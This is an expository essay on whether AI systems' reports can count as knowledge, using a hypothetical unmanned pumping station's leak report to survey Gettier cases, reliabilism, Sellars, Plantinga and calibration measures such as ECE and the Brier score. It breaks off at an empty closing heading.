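# Whether AI systems' reports can be knowledge, and whose standpoint decides

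## What would it mean for a machine's report to be knowledge?

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, how people acquire it and how it differs from a lucky guess. The knowers in its examples have nearly always been people, and occasionally animals. Computer systems now also produce statements in ordinary language, such as descriptions of what a camera shows or what a contract contains, and people act on them much as they would act on a colleague's word. Older theories of knowledge were not designed to answer whether such statements can be knowledge, or what would make them so, but they do bear on the question.

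Suppose a water company runs a pumping station with nobody on the floor. A camera watches the pipework, a pressure sensor sits on the line behind valve 3, and a program combines their data. The program displays the sentence "valve 3 is leaking" on a screen in the control room. The sentence is a report, meaning an output that states that something is the case, and it would be one even if the control room were empty. The operator at the screen has to decide whether to act on it.

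In a station like this, software converts the pressure reading into text and the camera frame into lists of numbers, then passes both to a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to continue text. The model computes a probability for each word fragment that could come next, adds one fragment, and repeats until the sentence is complete. It can produce a false sentence as smoothly as a true one, so the confident wording of "valve 3 is leaking" is evidence of a leak only if measurements show that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its reports that are true.

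Three questions about that morning are easily confused. Does the system know that valve 3 is leaking? Does the operator know it once she has accepted the report, meaning that she has taken it as a premise for reasoning or action? And who is entitled to say that either of them knows?

Whether the operator knows and whether the system knows can have different answers. A person who reads a mercury thermometer learns the temperature, and nobody supposes that the mercury knows it. Similarly, the operator might know about valve 3 even if the system knows nothing, perhaps because it has no beliefs at all. If programs can know things, the reverse is possible too. The system might know about the leak while the operator ignores the report after two false alarms that week, or believes it only because of a superstition that bad news always comes on a Monday. People might also disagree about whether the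 operator knew. She might write in the incident log that she did, and an investigator with the full maintenance file might deny it six months later. Anyone who makes such a judgement is an attributor, and whether one attributor's verdict is right for everybody is a further question.

### True belief and something more

Knowledge here means knowing that something is so, rather than knowing a person or knowing how to ride a bicycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the traditional account as three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient. For the operator to know that valve 3 is leaking, the valve must be leaking, she must believe that it is, and her belief must be justified.

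Truth is the least disputed of these conditions. Nobody can know that valve 3 is leaking if it isn't, however good the instruments are and however sure the operator is. Belief here means being sure of something or committed to it, which is more than thinking it fairly likely. Whether a machine can be in such a state is a separate dispute.

The remaining condition rules out reports that are true only by luck. Suppose a bug makes the program print "valve 3 is leaking" every Monday at noon, whatever the sensor reads, and one Monday at noon the valve does leak. The report is then true only as a guess about a coin toss can be true, and an operator who believed it for no other reason would not know about the leak.

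So knowledge needs something besides true belief. In *Warrant: The Sober Truth*, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga uses the word "warrant" for this further quality, enough of which separates knowledge from mere true belief. The definition deliberately leaves open what warrant consists in, which is useful here because the choice of words shouldn't settle whether a machine can have knowledge. One candidate is justification, in the sense of having good reasons for a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Reliabilism* notes that "justification" suggests having or giving reasons, but that some philosophers use it for anything that ties a belief closely enough to the truth. On the narrower use, one theory can say that warrant consists in justification, and another can deny it without contradicting itself.

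### The stuck sensor

If warrant were simply justification, the three conditions would be enough for knowledge. Edmund Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, argued that they are not. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification passes from a belief to whatever the person deduces from it. In his example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, without realising it. His conclusion is true and justified, but he does not know it, because the coins that make it true are in his own pocket and he has not counted them.

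The same kind of case can arise at the pumping station. Overnight the pressure sensor sticks at a low value typical of a leak. The camera picture is too dark to help, so the program relies on the sensor and reports "valve 3 is leaking". The operator has good reasons to believe this, because a technician checked the sensor last week and its earlier alarms were right. Valve 3 is in fact leaking, because a seal happened to give way at dawn. Her belief is true and well supported, but most people who consider such cases would say that she does not know. If the seal had held, the sensor would still have stuck at the same value and the program would have made the same report.

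Bertrand Russell gave a similar example before Gettier's paper. In *Human Knowledge* (1948), he described someone who looks at a stopped clock at the one moment when it happens to show the right time. Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, points out that Russell used the clock only against the idea that true belief is enough for knowledge, and so did not give the person good reasons for the belief. Such reasons are easy to supply, as Israel Scheffler argued in 1965. In Griffin's version, a repairer has just returned the clock, saying it works perfectly. The technician's check likewise gives a good reason to trust the pressure sensor.

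Adding a fourth condition, that the belief must not rest on a falsehood, may not solve the problem. It would rule out the operator's belief if she reasoned from the false premise that the sensor was responding to the pipe. But an operator with ten years at the panel may read the screen and believe it without reasoning at all, as a person who sees a dog believes that there is a dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a case of this kind against the proposal. A man in a park sees a robot dog that he could not tell from a real one and comes to believe that there is a dog in the field. He is right, because a real dog is standing nearby, hidden from his view. Arguably he has inferred nothing from a falsehood, and he still seems not to know.

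Robert Nozick proposed another repair in 1981 that handles the stuck sensor better. He required a knower's belief to be sensitive to the truth, meaning that the person would not believe the proposition if it were false. The operator's belief fails this test. Most epistemologists still reject the requirement because it leads to odd pairs of verdicts. For example, a man could know that he has hands but not know that he isn't the handless victim of a demon who deceives him into thinking he has them.

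Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that fixes of this kind will keep failing. As long as the added condition does not guarantee truth, in her view, one can find a justified belief that meets it but is false, then change the story so that the belief is true by luck. The stuck sensor example follows the same two steps, since the sensor first indicates a leak at a dry valve and the valve then starts to leak. Some philosophers have concluded that knowledge cannot be broken down into separate ingredients. Others include the absence of luck in the definition and then have to say which kinds of luck matter.

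On Plantinga's own theory, a belief has warrant when properly functioning faculties produce it in an environment that suits them, according to a design successfully aimed at truth. A person who glances at a stopped clock seems to meet these conditions, so Plantinga added a requirement that her immediate surroundings, which he calls the "minienvironment", not be misleading for the particular use she is making of her faculties. The operator's eyes and judgement are working as they should, but the stuck sensor makes her minienvironment misleading. If one extends the theory to machines and counts the sensor as part of the system, the stuck sensor is a malfunction in the would-be knower itself. Warrant is missing in both cases, but the explanation depends on whose knowledge is in question.

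### Internalism, externalism and reliabilism

Gettier's cases led philosophers to rethink the link between a belief and the fact it is about. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology*, the modern debate over what can count towards a belief's justification grew out of that rethinking.

Internalism is the view that what justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer, for instance by reflection or memory. A variant requires only that it be part of the believer's mental life, whether or not the believer can access it. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) defend a theory that usually goes with internalism, that the quality of the believer's evidence determines whether a belief is justified. Externalism is the view that facts the believer is unaware of can give a belief warrant. An externalist can still give weight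 to the believer's own reasons, since a theory that mixes both sorts of condition counts as externalist (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*).

The same entry gives a test that separates the two camps. Suppose two operators at two pumping stations are alike in everything they remember, see and think. Their screens show the same sentence and their maintenance logs read the same, but the sensor at one station works, while the sensor at the other drifted out of adjustment months ago without anyone noticing. Internalists about justification hold that the two operators are equally justified in believing that a valve is leaking. Externalists hold that they may not be. Internalists need not say that both operators know, since one of the reports may be false, and Gettier's cases show that even a true one may fall short of knowledge.

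Reliabilism, the best-known form of externalism, holds that warrant comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, the classic statement of the view, Goldman (1979) began by asking what bad ways of forming beliefs have in common. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation tend to produce error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truths. He proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that causes it, and he denied that the believer must know, or be able to find out, that the process is reliable. The process does not have to be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. He left the required degree of reliability vague because the ordinary idea of justification is vague there too.

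Goldman required only conditional reliability of reasoning, because reasoning cannot be expected to turn false premises into true conclusions. Its outputs must be mostly true when its inputs are true. Similarly, the program at the station could be very good at turning accurate readings into accurate sentences and still report a leak that is not there because the sensor has stuck. Goldman, "with some hesitation", counted only what happens inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process. A pumping station has no such natural boundary, so anyone applying the theory to it must first say whether the sensor is part of the process or part of the world the process responds to.

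Reliabilism can be a theory of justification, as it was for Goldman in 1979, or a theory of knowledge that makes no separate mention of justification. In either form, reliability alone does not solve the problem of the stuck sensor. A type of sensor that is almost always right is still reliable over the long run if one sensor sticks one night, and that sensor's report can still be true by accident. Goldman acknowledged that a justified true belief might fail some further condition for knowledge, of the kind philosophers had been discussing since Gettier.

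### Three standpoints

Applied to the report about valve 3, these theories suggest different places to look for its warrant.

One is the system's own standpoint. Applied to a machine, the internalist demand concerns the information available to the system about its own reliability, such as the result of a self-test or a record of past errors. Internalists wrote about believers with minds, so it is not obvious what "available to the system" should mean. For example, it is unclear whether a value stored in memory counts as available if the program never consults it.

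A second approach, reliabilism, holds that no standpoint matters. A report's warrant depends on how often the process behind it gets things right, whether or not anybody knows how often that is. This approach suits instruments well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reliabilist Epistemology* records that David Armstrong, an early defender of the idea, compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature.

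The remaining candidate is the standpoint of whoever relies on the report or judges it. The same entry describes "approved-list" reliabilism, which starts from how people actually assign praise and blame for beliefs. They form opinions about which processes have a good record, keep a mental list of approved and disapproved ones, and call a belief justified if its source is on the approved list or closely resembles something there. This account is only psychological unless one adds that the list helps determine whether the judgement is true, which makes it a claim about warrant. Philosophers who add this disagree over whether the relevant list is the speaker's or the assessor's. At the station, either person could be the operator, an engineer or a regulator.

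The three can conflict over a single report. Suppose the sensor works, and 98 of every 100 leak reports from the station are true. The system has no record of this and no self-test. The operator distrusts the sensor because she has just come from a station where sensors of the same make failed constantly. Given the sensor's actual reliability, the report is well placed to have warrant, but neither the system's own information nor the operator's list supports it. Now suppose the sensor decays over the winter until half of its leak reports are false. A faulty self-test keeps returning "normal", and a new operator trusts the panel because of its past record. The system's own information and the operator's list now support the report, but the facts about its reliability do not.

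## Can a system know something it can give no reasons for?

Suppose again that the pressure sensor works, that 98 of every 100 leak reports from the station are true, and that the software has no record of this and no self-test. The station is then like a good thermometer. Anyone who knows its history can rely on it, but if the operator asked why she should believe that valve 3 is leaking, it could give no reason. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued that a human observer in that position would not have knowledge. Reliabilists think his requirement is too strict, and much of the later debate is about hypothetical people who are nearly always right about something without knowing why.

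### Authority and recognition

In *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, part VIII of "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind", Sellars (1956) asked how an observation report such as "this is green" gets its authority, or claim to be believed. He allowed that something could be a report even if no one addressed it to anyone, so his argument can extend to a sentence on a screen in an empty room.

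People don't normally infer "this is green" from other statements, so its authority cannot come entirely from them. Traditional empiricists say this authority comes from an inner awareness that the thing is green, which needs no further justification and which the words merely express. Sellars rejected this view as a form of the Myth of the Given, his name for the idea that people can know some facts without knowing anything else.

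He then considered an account without the inner awareness, on which "this is green" expresses knowledge if the speaker has acquired a tendency to say it when, and only when, he is looking at a green object in standard conditions, such as good daylight. The philosopher H. H. Price had criticised this idea as the "thermometer view". Sellars agreed that it fails as it stands, asked what one would have to add to it, and described two hurdles.

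One requirement is that the report have authority. On the thermometer view, a report can have authority only in the sense that someone can infer that a green object is present from the fact that the speaker made the report. Sellars was prepared to accept this. He thought a report can be correct because it belongs to a general pattern of behaviour that a community of speakers reasonably supports. The leak report easily meets this requirement, since an engineer who knows the station's record can infer from the sentence on the screen that the valve is very probably leaking.

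The other hurdle, which Sellars called the decisive one, is that the person making the report must recognise its authority, so she must be able to infer from her own words that a green object is present. For this she needs the concepts of green, of making such a report and of standard conditions, and she must know that her reports are reliable signs of green objects in those conditions. On this view, nobody can know by looking that one thing is green without knowing some general facts about which things are signs of others.

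The station cannot meet Sellars's requirement that it recognize the authority of its own report. Its software contains no information about how its reports relate to leaks, so it could not infer a leak from having reported one. On Sellars's account, the report therefore has authority but does not express any knowledge of the system's own. The engineer who reads it can still come to know about the leak.

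Sellars gave two reasons for such a strong demand. First, a statement may express conviction but not knowledge if making it has no connection with what gives it authority. Second, someone who merely says "green" in front of green things in good light does not yet have the concept of green, because she must also know that such light is right for judging colours. A serious difficulty for this view is that a small child who says "the cup is green" may know nothing about which conditions are right for judging colours. Sellars would have to say that the child's words only resemble an expression of knowledge.

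Sellars's view also seems to lead to a regress. A person would ordinarily learn that her colour reports are reliable from earlier observations of coloured things. If those observations were knowledge, they depended on still earlier knowledge about reliability, and so on without end. Sellars replied that the earlier observations need not have been knowledge when they happened. In his example, Jones spent his childhood saying "green" at green things out of habit. The adult Jones must know that his reports are reliable and be able to cite past cases in support. To do so, he must remember that certain things were green and that he said so, but he need not have known at the time that they were green.

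This reply depends on Sellars's claim that when we call a state knowledge, we are not describing it empirically but placing it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say and can be asked to. That is why an episode that was once mere habit can later serve as evidence.

### The externalist reply

Externalists agree that a report needs a connection with the truth but deny that the reporter has to recognise that connection. Mattey (2002) explains in *Externalism and the Truth Connection* that David Armstrong, in his comparison with a thermometer, required a law-like connection between belief and fact, so that if the person has the belief, it must be true. A record of 98 in 100 would not meet this requirement by itself. The station would meet it only if the two failures came from conditions outside some normal range and the connection held without exception inside that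 range.

Goldman, a reliabilist, used the case of forgotten evidence to argue that a believer need not be able to defend a justified belief. Someone may have learned a fact from excellent evidence years ago and still remember it after forgetting what that evidence was and where it came from. She could not defend the belief if asked, yet she still seems justified in holding it. Much of what people know about history and geography is probably like this. A defender of Sellars could answer that she still has a general reason, which is that her memory for such things is usually good, but that reason doesn't explain how she came to believe this particular fact.

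Goldman's theory also makes justification depend on a belief's whole history, so good reasoning justifies a conclusion only if the beliefs it started from were justified. Suppose one module at the station guesses the pressure whenever the sensor signal drops out, and the language model then reasons faultlessly from the guess. Goldman would not count that reasoning as enough for knowledge, because the pressure value it started from was not justified.

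A reliabilist reaches the opposite verdict from Sellars on the ordinary leak report. The missing self-test doesn't matter if the path from pipe to screen is reliable throughout. But Goldman's theory is about processes that produce beliefs, so under it the system has knowledge only if its report expresses a belief, or if something else in the system plays the role of a belief.

### An expert who distrusts her own eye

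Robert Brandom, a philosopher heavily influenced by Sellars, nevertheless thought the reliabilists were partly right. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000) he describes an expert on Central American pottery who can tell Toltec fragments from Aztec ones by looking at them. She cannot say what features she is responding to, and she distrusts beliefs she forms this way. Before she tells colleagues anything, she examines the fragment under a microscope and runs chemical tests. Her colleagues have noticed over the years that her first impressions are nearly always right. Brandom thinks that when the tests confirm one of these impressions, her colleagues can reasonably say she already knew.

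Sellars requires a knower to recognize her own reliability, and Brandom's pottery expert does not. Brandom still attributes knowledge to her, but he does not conclude that reasons are irrelevant. When her colleagues call her reliable, they endorse an inference from her belief that a fragment is Toltec to the conclusion that it is. They therefore have a reason to share her belief, even though she doesn't think she has one.

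Brandom accepts that someone can sometimes know something without being able to give reasons, but he denies that all knowledge could be like this. Knowledge requires belief, and a belief must have definite content. On his account, the expert's belief that a fragment is Toltec gets its content partly from its connections with other claims. For instance, it rules out the fragment's being Aztec, and it is a reason for dating the site to one period rather than another. If nobody in a community ever gave or asked for a reason, its members might still respond to pots as dependably as a trained parrot responds to red things, but their responses would not be beliefs about pottery. So the expert's knowledge without reasons depends on a practice in which people, including the expert, usually have reasons.

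A reliabilist can accept much of this argument. Even if a belief gets its content from its inferential connections, it doesn't follow that the believer must be able to show that her source is reliable. She might know what follows from a fragment's being Toltec but be unable to say how she recognised it. Brandom's conclusion is compatible with very many exceptions, so long as some background of reasons remains. A reliabilist who rejects his account of content need not accept even that conclusion.

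Whether the pumping station could be such an exception depends on what else its software does. Suppose the software can support some of its other claims and uses "valve 3 is leaking" as a premise, lowering its forecast of the water reaching the town and dropping an earlier report that the line was sound. The leak report might then be like the expert's first impression, with the company's engineers in the position of her colleagues. If all the program ever does is print the sentence when the pressure falls, it has no supported claims to which the report could be an exception, and Brandom would attribute the knowledge to the engineers instead.

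### Norman and Mr Truetemp

In "Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge" (1980), Laurence BonJour tried to show that reliability is not enough for knowledge, even in a person with an otherwise ordinary mind. In one example, Samantha believes through clairvoyance that the President is in New York, despite good evidence that he is elsewhere. She is right, but a reliabilist could say that she should have heeded the contrary evidence. BonJour therefore described a case without contrary evidence. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects under certain conditions, but he has no evidence for or against the possibility of clairvoyance or his having it. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, again with no evidence either way. BonJour concluded that Norman is irrational to hold the belief and does not know.

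BonJour later rewrote the case with a clairvoyant called Amanda. Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, quotes his complaint that, as far as Amanda can tell, her belief is no better than "a stray hunch". The internalist has the same complaint about the station, because nothing available to its software distinguishes a leak report that came from a working sensor from one caused by the Monday-noon bug.

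Keith Lehrer's example in *Theory of Knowledge* (1990) is even closer to the station, since it contains a sensor and a computer. A surgeon implants a device in the head of a Mr Truetemp without his knowledge. Its tip sits on his scalp and measures the temperature, and the device makes him think of the reading. He is slightly puzzled at how often he thinks about the temperature, but he never checks a thermometer and accepts the thoughts without reflection. Lehrer says that when Truetemp correctly thinks it is 104 degrees, he surely does not know that it is.

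According to Mattey, Lehrer's reason is that possessing correct information differs from knowing that it is correct, and Truetemp only possesses the information. By the same distinction, the station's leak report is correct information, but the system does not know that it is correct. Mattey doubts that Lehrer and the externalists really disagree. He borrows two terms from Ernest Sosa: "animal knowledge", which is a suitable response to one's surroundings, and "reflective knowledge", which requires a view of how one is connected to the facts. He suggests that externalists are describing the first and Lehrer the second. The station could then have something like animal knowledge without reflective knowledge. An operator deciding whether to shut off the water may still want to know which kind she should require.

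### What the two cases prove

Both cases depend on readers sharing the intuition that Norman and Truetemp do not know. According to Nagel, Goldman shares it but explains it as a side effect of how people judge. They compare a way of forming beliefs with familiar good and bad examples, and neither Norman's nor Truetemp's matches a good one. Truetemp's thoughts come without any sensation of heat, so they don't resemble ordinary perception. If Goldman is right, people's first reactions to a machine's report are poor evidence about whether it is knowledge, because a sentence from a language model doesn't resemble ordinary perception either. Nagel objects that people should be undecided about a process unlike any familiar example, whereas most readers feel quite sure that Truetemp does not know.

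Nagel's own explanation is that, on the most natural reading, the beliefs in these stories are not reliably formed. The implant makes Truetemp think of a temperature, which is not yet believing it, and he then accepts this puzzling thought without reflection. Accepting whatever odd thoughts come into one's head is a bad way of forming beliefs, even for someone whose odd thoughts have all been true so far, because reliability depends on what the process tends to produce and not just on its past results. On another reading, Truetemp does not accept the thought in a separate step, and the belief simply arises, as perceptual beliefs do. His beliefs are then reliably formed, but Nagel thinks readers find it hard to imagine such unselfconscious belief and so judge it badly.

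Her analysis suggests looking at each stage a report passes through on its way to the screen. If the station's last module prints whatever the sensor module sends, it would print nonsense too, and one could call the whole process unreliable even after years of true reports. If it compares the pressure reading with the camera picture and holds back the report when they disagree, the objection is much weaker. Lehrer can reply that, as he stipulated, Truetemp's unreflective acceptance is itself an effect of the implant, so one might describe the final stage as accepting the thoughts this device produces, which is very reliable. Choosing between the broad and the narrow description is the problem of the reference class, the set of cases over which one counts successes.

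James Beebe argued in 2004 that the Truetemp story leaves too much out, since connecting a sensor to a person's brain is not enough to give him a working new sense. Sankey's *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* summarises Beebe as saying that the case does less damage to reliabilism once we recognise how much neural and cognitive adjustment Truetemp must have undergone. A man whose brain had adapted in this way would be harder to dismiss as someone with stray thoughts. This reply applies only partly to the station. A trained network has also gone through a long adjustment, but Beebe's point depends on the new sense becoming part of a mind that already knows a great deal, and a leak detector may have no such mind.

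Sankey accepts that Truetemp lacks knowledge and says this is because he lacks intellectual virtue. Some virtue epistemologists define a virtue as a dependable ability, which they sometimes describe as a skill, like that of an archer who has practised under a teacher. Truetemp never practised telling the temperature. Others define a virtue as a character trait. Truetemp is not curious about his strange beliefs, and he is not conscientious enough to hold back from beliefs he has no grounds for, although he is not to blame, since the operation caused his lack of interest. Sankey concedes that the case is still a counterexample to process reliabilism.

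On either version, the leak report seems not to count as knowledge, although a trained model is a stranger case than Truetemp because developers adjust it after its errors over a very large number of examples. This looks more like an archer's practice than an operation, though one may object that the developers do the work, as the surgeon did. Requiring practice is a problem in any case, because Sankey also lists perception and memory among the abilities virtue reliabilists have in mind, and describes these as natural endowments. Nobody painstakingly learned to see colours, so if practice were essential, neither ordinary sight nor the implant would provide knowledge.

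In BonJour's cases, readers must judge how things look from Norman's point of view while treating the process that gives him his beliefs as entirely separate from it. Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, denies that a person's perspective and psychological processes can be separated so easily. This worry is serious for people but less so for the station, where an engineer can point to the sensor, the program and the table of stored test results, and can say which of them the program reads.

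### Defeaters and design

Alvin Plantinga explains Norman's failure without giving up externalism. On his account, Norman's belief has a defeater, something that takes away the warrant it would otherwise have. An adult whose mind is working properly knows that people do not usually learn the whereabouts of presidents by clairvoyance, so he ought to be suspicious if he finds himself with such a belief for no apparent reason. BonJour stipulated that Norman has no such reason for doubt, but the stipulation is hard to keep in mind while imagining a normal person. Goldman also strengthened his theory later in his 1979 paper, adding that a belief is not justified if the believer had another reliable process available that would have led him to give it up. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) argued that several other reliabilist replies fail and that the most promising reply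 appeals to a higher-order defeater, which casts doubt on the source of the belief and is explained in terms of proper function.

At the station, the defence of the leak report depends largely on which reasons for doubt the software could have found. If the program can read a maintenance file that records the sensor drifting, a defence that ignores the file looks weak. If the file is in a cabinet in the engineer's office, only she has a defeater.

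Plantinga also disagrees with reliabilists about cases where nobody has any reason for doubt. In *Warrant* he imagines a brain lesion that happens to make the person who has it believe they have a lesion. The belief is true, and pressure on that part of the brain might produce it every time. He argues that it still has no warrant, because the brain is not supposed to produce beliefs that way. A thing's design plan specifies what it is supposed to do, and Plantinga treats the plan as a set of triples, each made up of a circumstance, the right response to it and the purpose the response serves. He applies the idea to organisms and to artefacts, including computers, though he does not claim that computers have warranted beliefs.

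For the pressure sensor and the program, one triple might consist of a sustained fall in pressure while the pump is running, the sentence "valve 3 is leaking", and the purpose of giving a true report. If the plan is good and the equipment works according to it in suitable surroundings, the leak report has the kind of warrant Plantinga describes without needing a self-test, provided we are willing to treat reports like beliefs.

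Plantinga and a simple reliabilist can still disagree about whether the same message has warrant. Suppose water from valve 3 drips into a junction box and causes a short circuit that makes the program print "valve 3 is leaking". This happens whenever the valve leaks and at no other time. A simple reliabilist would give the message warrant because it is reliable. Plantinga would not, because he would consider it an accidental by-product, like the squawk a refrigerator makes in one of his examples when a screwdriver touches a certain wire.

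The designers' purposes matter as well. Suppose an engineer set the alarm threshold very low because a missed leak is far worse than a wasted visit. The program works as she intended when it reports a leak on slight evidence, but she designed that part of it to avoid missed leaks rather than to produce true reports. If leaks were so common at this station that most of the alarms were true anyway, a reliabilist might grant them warrant, but Plantinga would not, because he requires a design aimed at truth.

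With a language model it is harder to tell what the design plan is. Its developers choose the training material and the measure of success, but training determines how the model responds to a particular input, so nobody specified a response to a dim picture of valve 3. *Warrant* limits the design plan to circumstances that the designers plan for or have in mind, and whatever the thing would do in other circumstances belongs to what Plantinga calls its "max plan". A good answer about an unforeseen picture might belong only to the max plan. The water company could reply that adapting the model to the station gave it a new design plan, since Plantinga allows that an owner who turns a refrigerator into a food warmer has given it a new one.

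That allowance also creates a problem with Truetemp. The surgeon designed the implant to produce accurate thoughts about the temperature, so perhaps he gave Truetemp a new design plan, aimed at truth and carried out perfectly. If so, proper function alone would not explain why Truetemp lacks knowledge, and Plantinga would have to rely on the defeater.

A plan need not come from a conscious designer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Proper Functionalism* mentions that Ruth Millikan and Peter Graham explain proper function through evolution, and Graham's *Intelligent Design and Selective History* treats both selection and design as sources of purposes. Training also keeps some responses and removes others, so one might try to find a network's functions in its training history instead of in its developers' intentions. But training selects for whatever responses scored well,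 and these may not be true reports.

*Reliabilism, proper function, and serendipitous malfunction* (2007) criticises Plantinga for building creationism into his idea of design. That objection doesn't apply to the pumping station, which people designed, but lucky faults are a problem for artefacts too. Plantinga discusses a radio that works better after a small rock falls on it, and admits it is unclear whether the radio is then working properly. If a knock from a ladder turned the station's camera to a better angle and made its reports more accurate, most engineers would trust the reports more. It would be odd to say the reports had lost their warrant because nobody had planned the angle.

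### "My readings are reliable in daylight"

Suppose the system now adds the sentence "my readings are reliable in daylight" to its leak reports. For a reliabilist, this does not affect the warrant of the leak report. For Sellars it might, because the sentence has the form he asked for, connecting a type of report with a type of fact and naming the standard conditions.

If the program prints the sentence about its reliability under every report, whatever the time of day, the sentence does no more than a label on the camera's casing. If a language model composes it, the model may be repeating a phrase common in equipment manuals, and the sentence could be true of this camera by luck. In both cases the sentence is another report, so we can ask what authority it has and whether the system recognises that authority. A third sentence, "my statements about my reliability are reliable", would raise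 the same questions. The system also cannot use the original sentence to infer that there is a leak unless it can tell whether it is daylight.

Sellars did not stop the regress for Jones by giving him another statement to make. Jones can infer from his words that a green object is present, and he can cite past cases that support the inference. So we can imagine a better system that stores, for each leak report, the light level and what a technician found on opening the valve. Of 400 daytime reports, 392 were true, but of 200 night-time reports, only 120 were. The system checks the light before it reports, marks its night-time reports as doubtful, produces the relevant entries when the operator asks for them, and stops claiming to be reliable in daylight if its daytime record gets worse.

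This system does most of what Jones does. It can later use its early reports as evidence even if they were not knowledge when it made them, just as Jones can with his childhood habits. But the technician's findings are essential, because if the program filled in the column of confirmed leaks from its own later readings, a sensor stuck at a low value would appear to have a perfect record.

The objection that looking up entries and withdrawing claims are only programmed responses, and the system therefore only a thermometer with more parts, would also count against Jones, since a physiologist could describe his replies as responses of his nervous system. A better objection is that Sellars requires the system to know that its reports are reliable, and even a very good record does not amount to knowing this unless the system has beliefs. The stored record gives the system something to cite, which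 the printed sentence did not, but it cannot by itself answer this second objection.

Mattey offers externalists a way to accept part of the demand for recognition. They could agree that knowledge requires the subject to evaluate a claim before accepting it, but insist that the evaluation only has to be reliable. The check against the technician's findings would then be enough if it were reliable, without a further check. Lehrer would want more, because he thinks the subject must understand how to meet objections to what she accepts. Suppose the operator points out that it is daylight but there is fog on the lens. A system that just repeats its 98 per cent success rate in daylight has not met her objection. It would at least respond to the objection if it searched its record for foggy mornings, found only three, and withdrew its claim to be reliable until someone wiped the lens.

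## How well does an AI system's confidence match its accuracy?

The station that stores its technician's findings could print a number beside each leak report, 98 per cent by day and 60 per cent by night, instead of marking some reports as doubtful. If these numbers are right, they are more useful to an operator than a general assurance of reliability, but the operator cannot tell from one report whether they are right. If the screen shows "valve 3 is leaking, 90 per cent" and the technician finds a dry valve, the figure may still have been right, since one in ten such reports should be false.

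### Measuring the match

A system is calibrated if, of the reports it makes with confidence p, a fraction p are true. The usual measure of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the reports into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of true reports, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

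$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{share true}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of reports in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total.

Suppose the station makes 100 reports at 90 per cent confidence, of which 70 are true, and 100 at 60 per cent, of which 60 are true. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the reports, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10.

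The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a true report and 0 for a false one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

At 90 per cent confidence, each of the 70 true reports adds 0.01 and each of the 30 false ones adds 0.81, for a total of 25. At 60 per cent, each of the 60 true reports adds 0.16 and each of the 40 false ones adds 0.36, for a total of 24. Dividing the combined 49 by 200 reports gives a Brier score of 0.245. Lower scores are better, and this one is only slightly better than the 0.25 a system would get by saying "50 per cent" every time.

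The Brier score has the advantage that a system cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. If a report has a chance q of being true and the system states p, the expected squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and its value also depends on the choice of bins. If 80 of 100 reports made with 90 per cent confidence were true, and 70 of 100 made with 60 per cent confidence were true, separate bins would give an ECE of 0.10. A single bin would give zero, because the average confidence and the share of true reports would both be 75 per cent.

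### Calibrated and uninformative

If the station's software were replaced with a program that attached "65 per cent" to every report, the new program would be perfectly calibrated on the 200 reports in the example, with an ECE of zero, because 130 of them (65 per cent) were true. But an operator with time to check only one of two reports could not use it to choose between them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has no calibration error but gives right and wrong answers identical scores.

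Even on the Brier score, the constant program does better here, at 0.2275 against 0.245. The original system does carry some information, since its 90 per cent reports are true more often than its 60 per cent ones, but its overconfidence worsens the score by more than this information improves it. If an engineer relabelled every "90 per cent" as "70 per cent", the score would fall to 0.225, slightly better than the constant program's.

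So we need to measure separately whether confidence is higher for true reports than for false ones. *CALIBER* (2026) calls this failure prediction, as opposed to absolute calibration. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true report has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. The constant program scores 0.5, which is chance, and a system whose true reports all have higher confidence than its false ones scores 1. The original system scores about 0.55. Relabelling its 90 per cent reports doesn't change this score, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences.

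Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a whole population of outputs, which brings back the reference class problem. The station's day-and-night record contains 600 leak reports, of which 512 were true. A confidence of 85 per cent on every report would be calibrated over the whole record, but too low for the daytime reports and much too high for the night-time ones.

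### Where the number comes from

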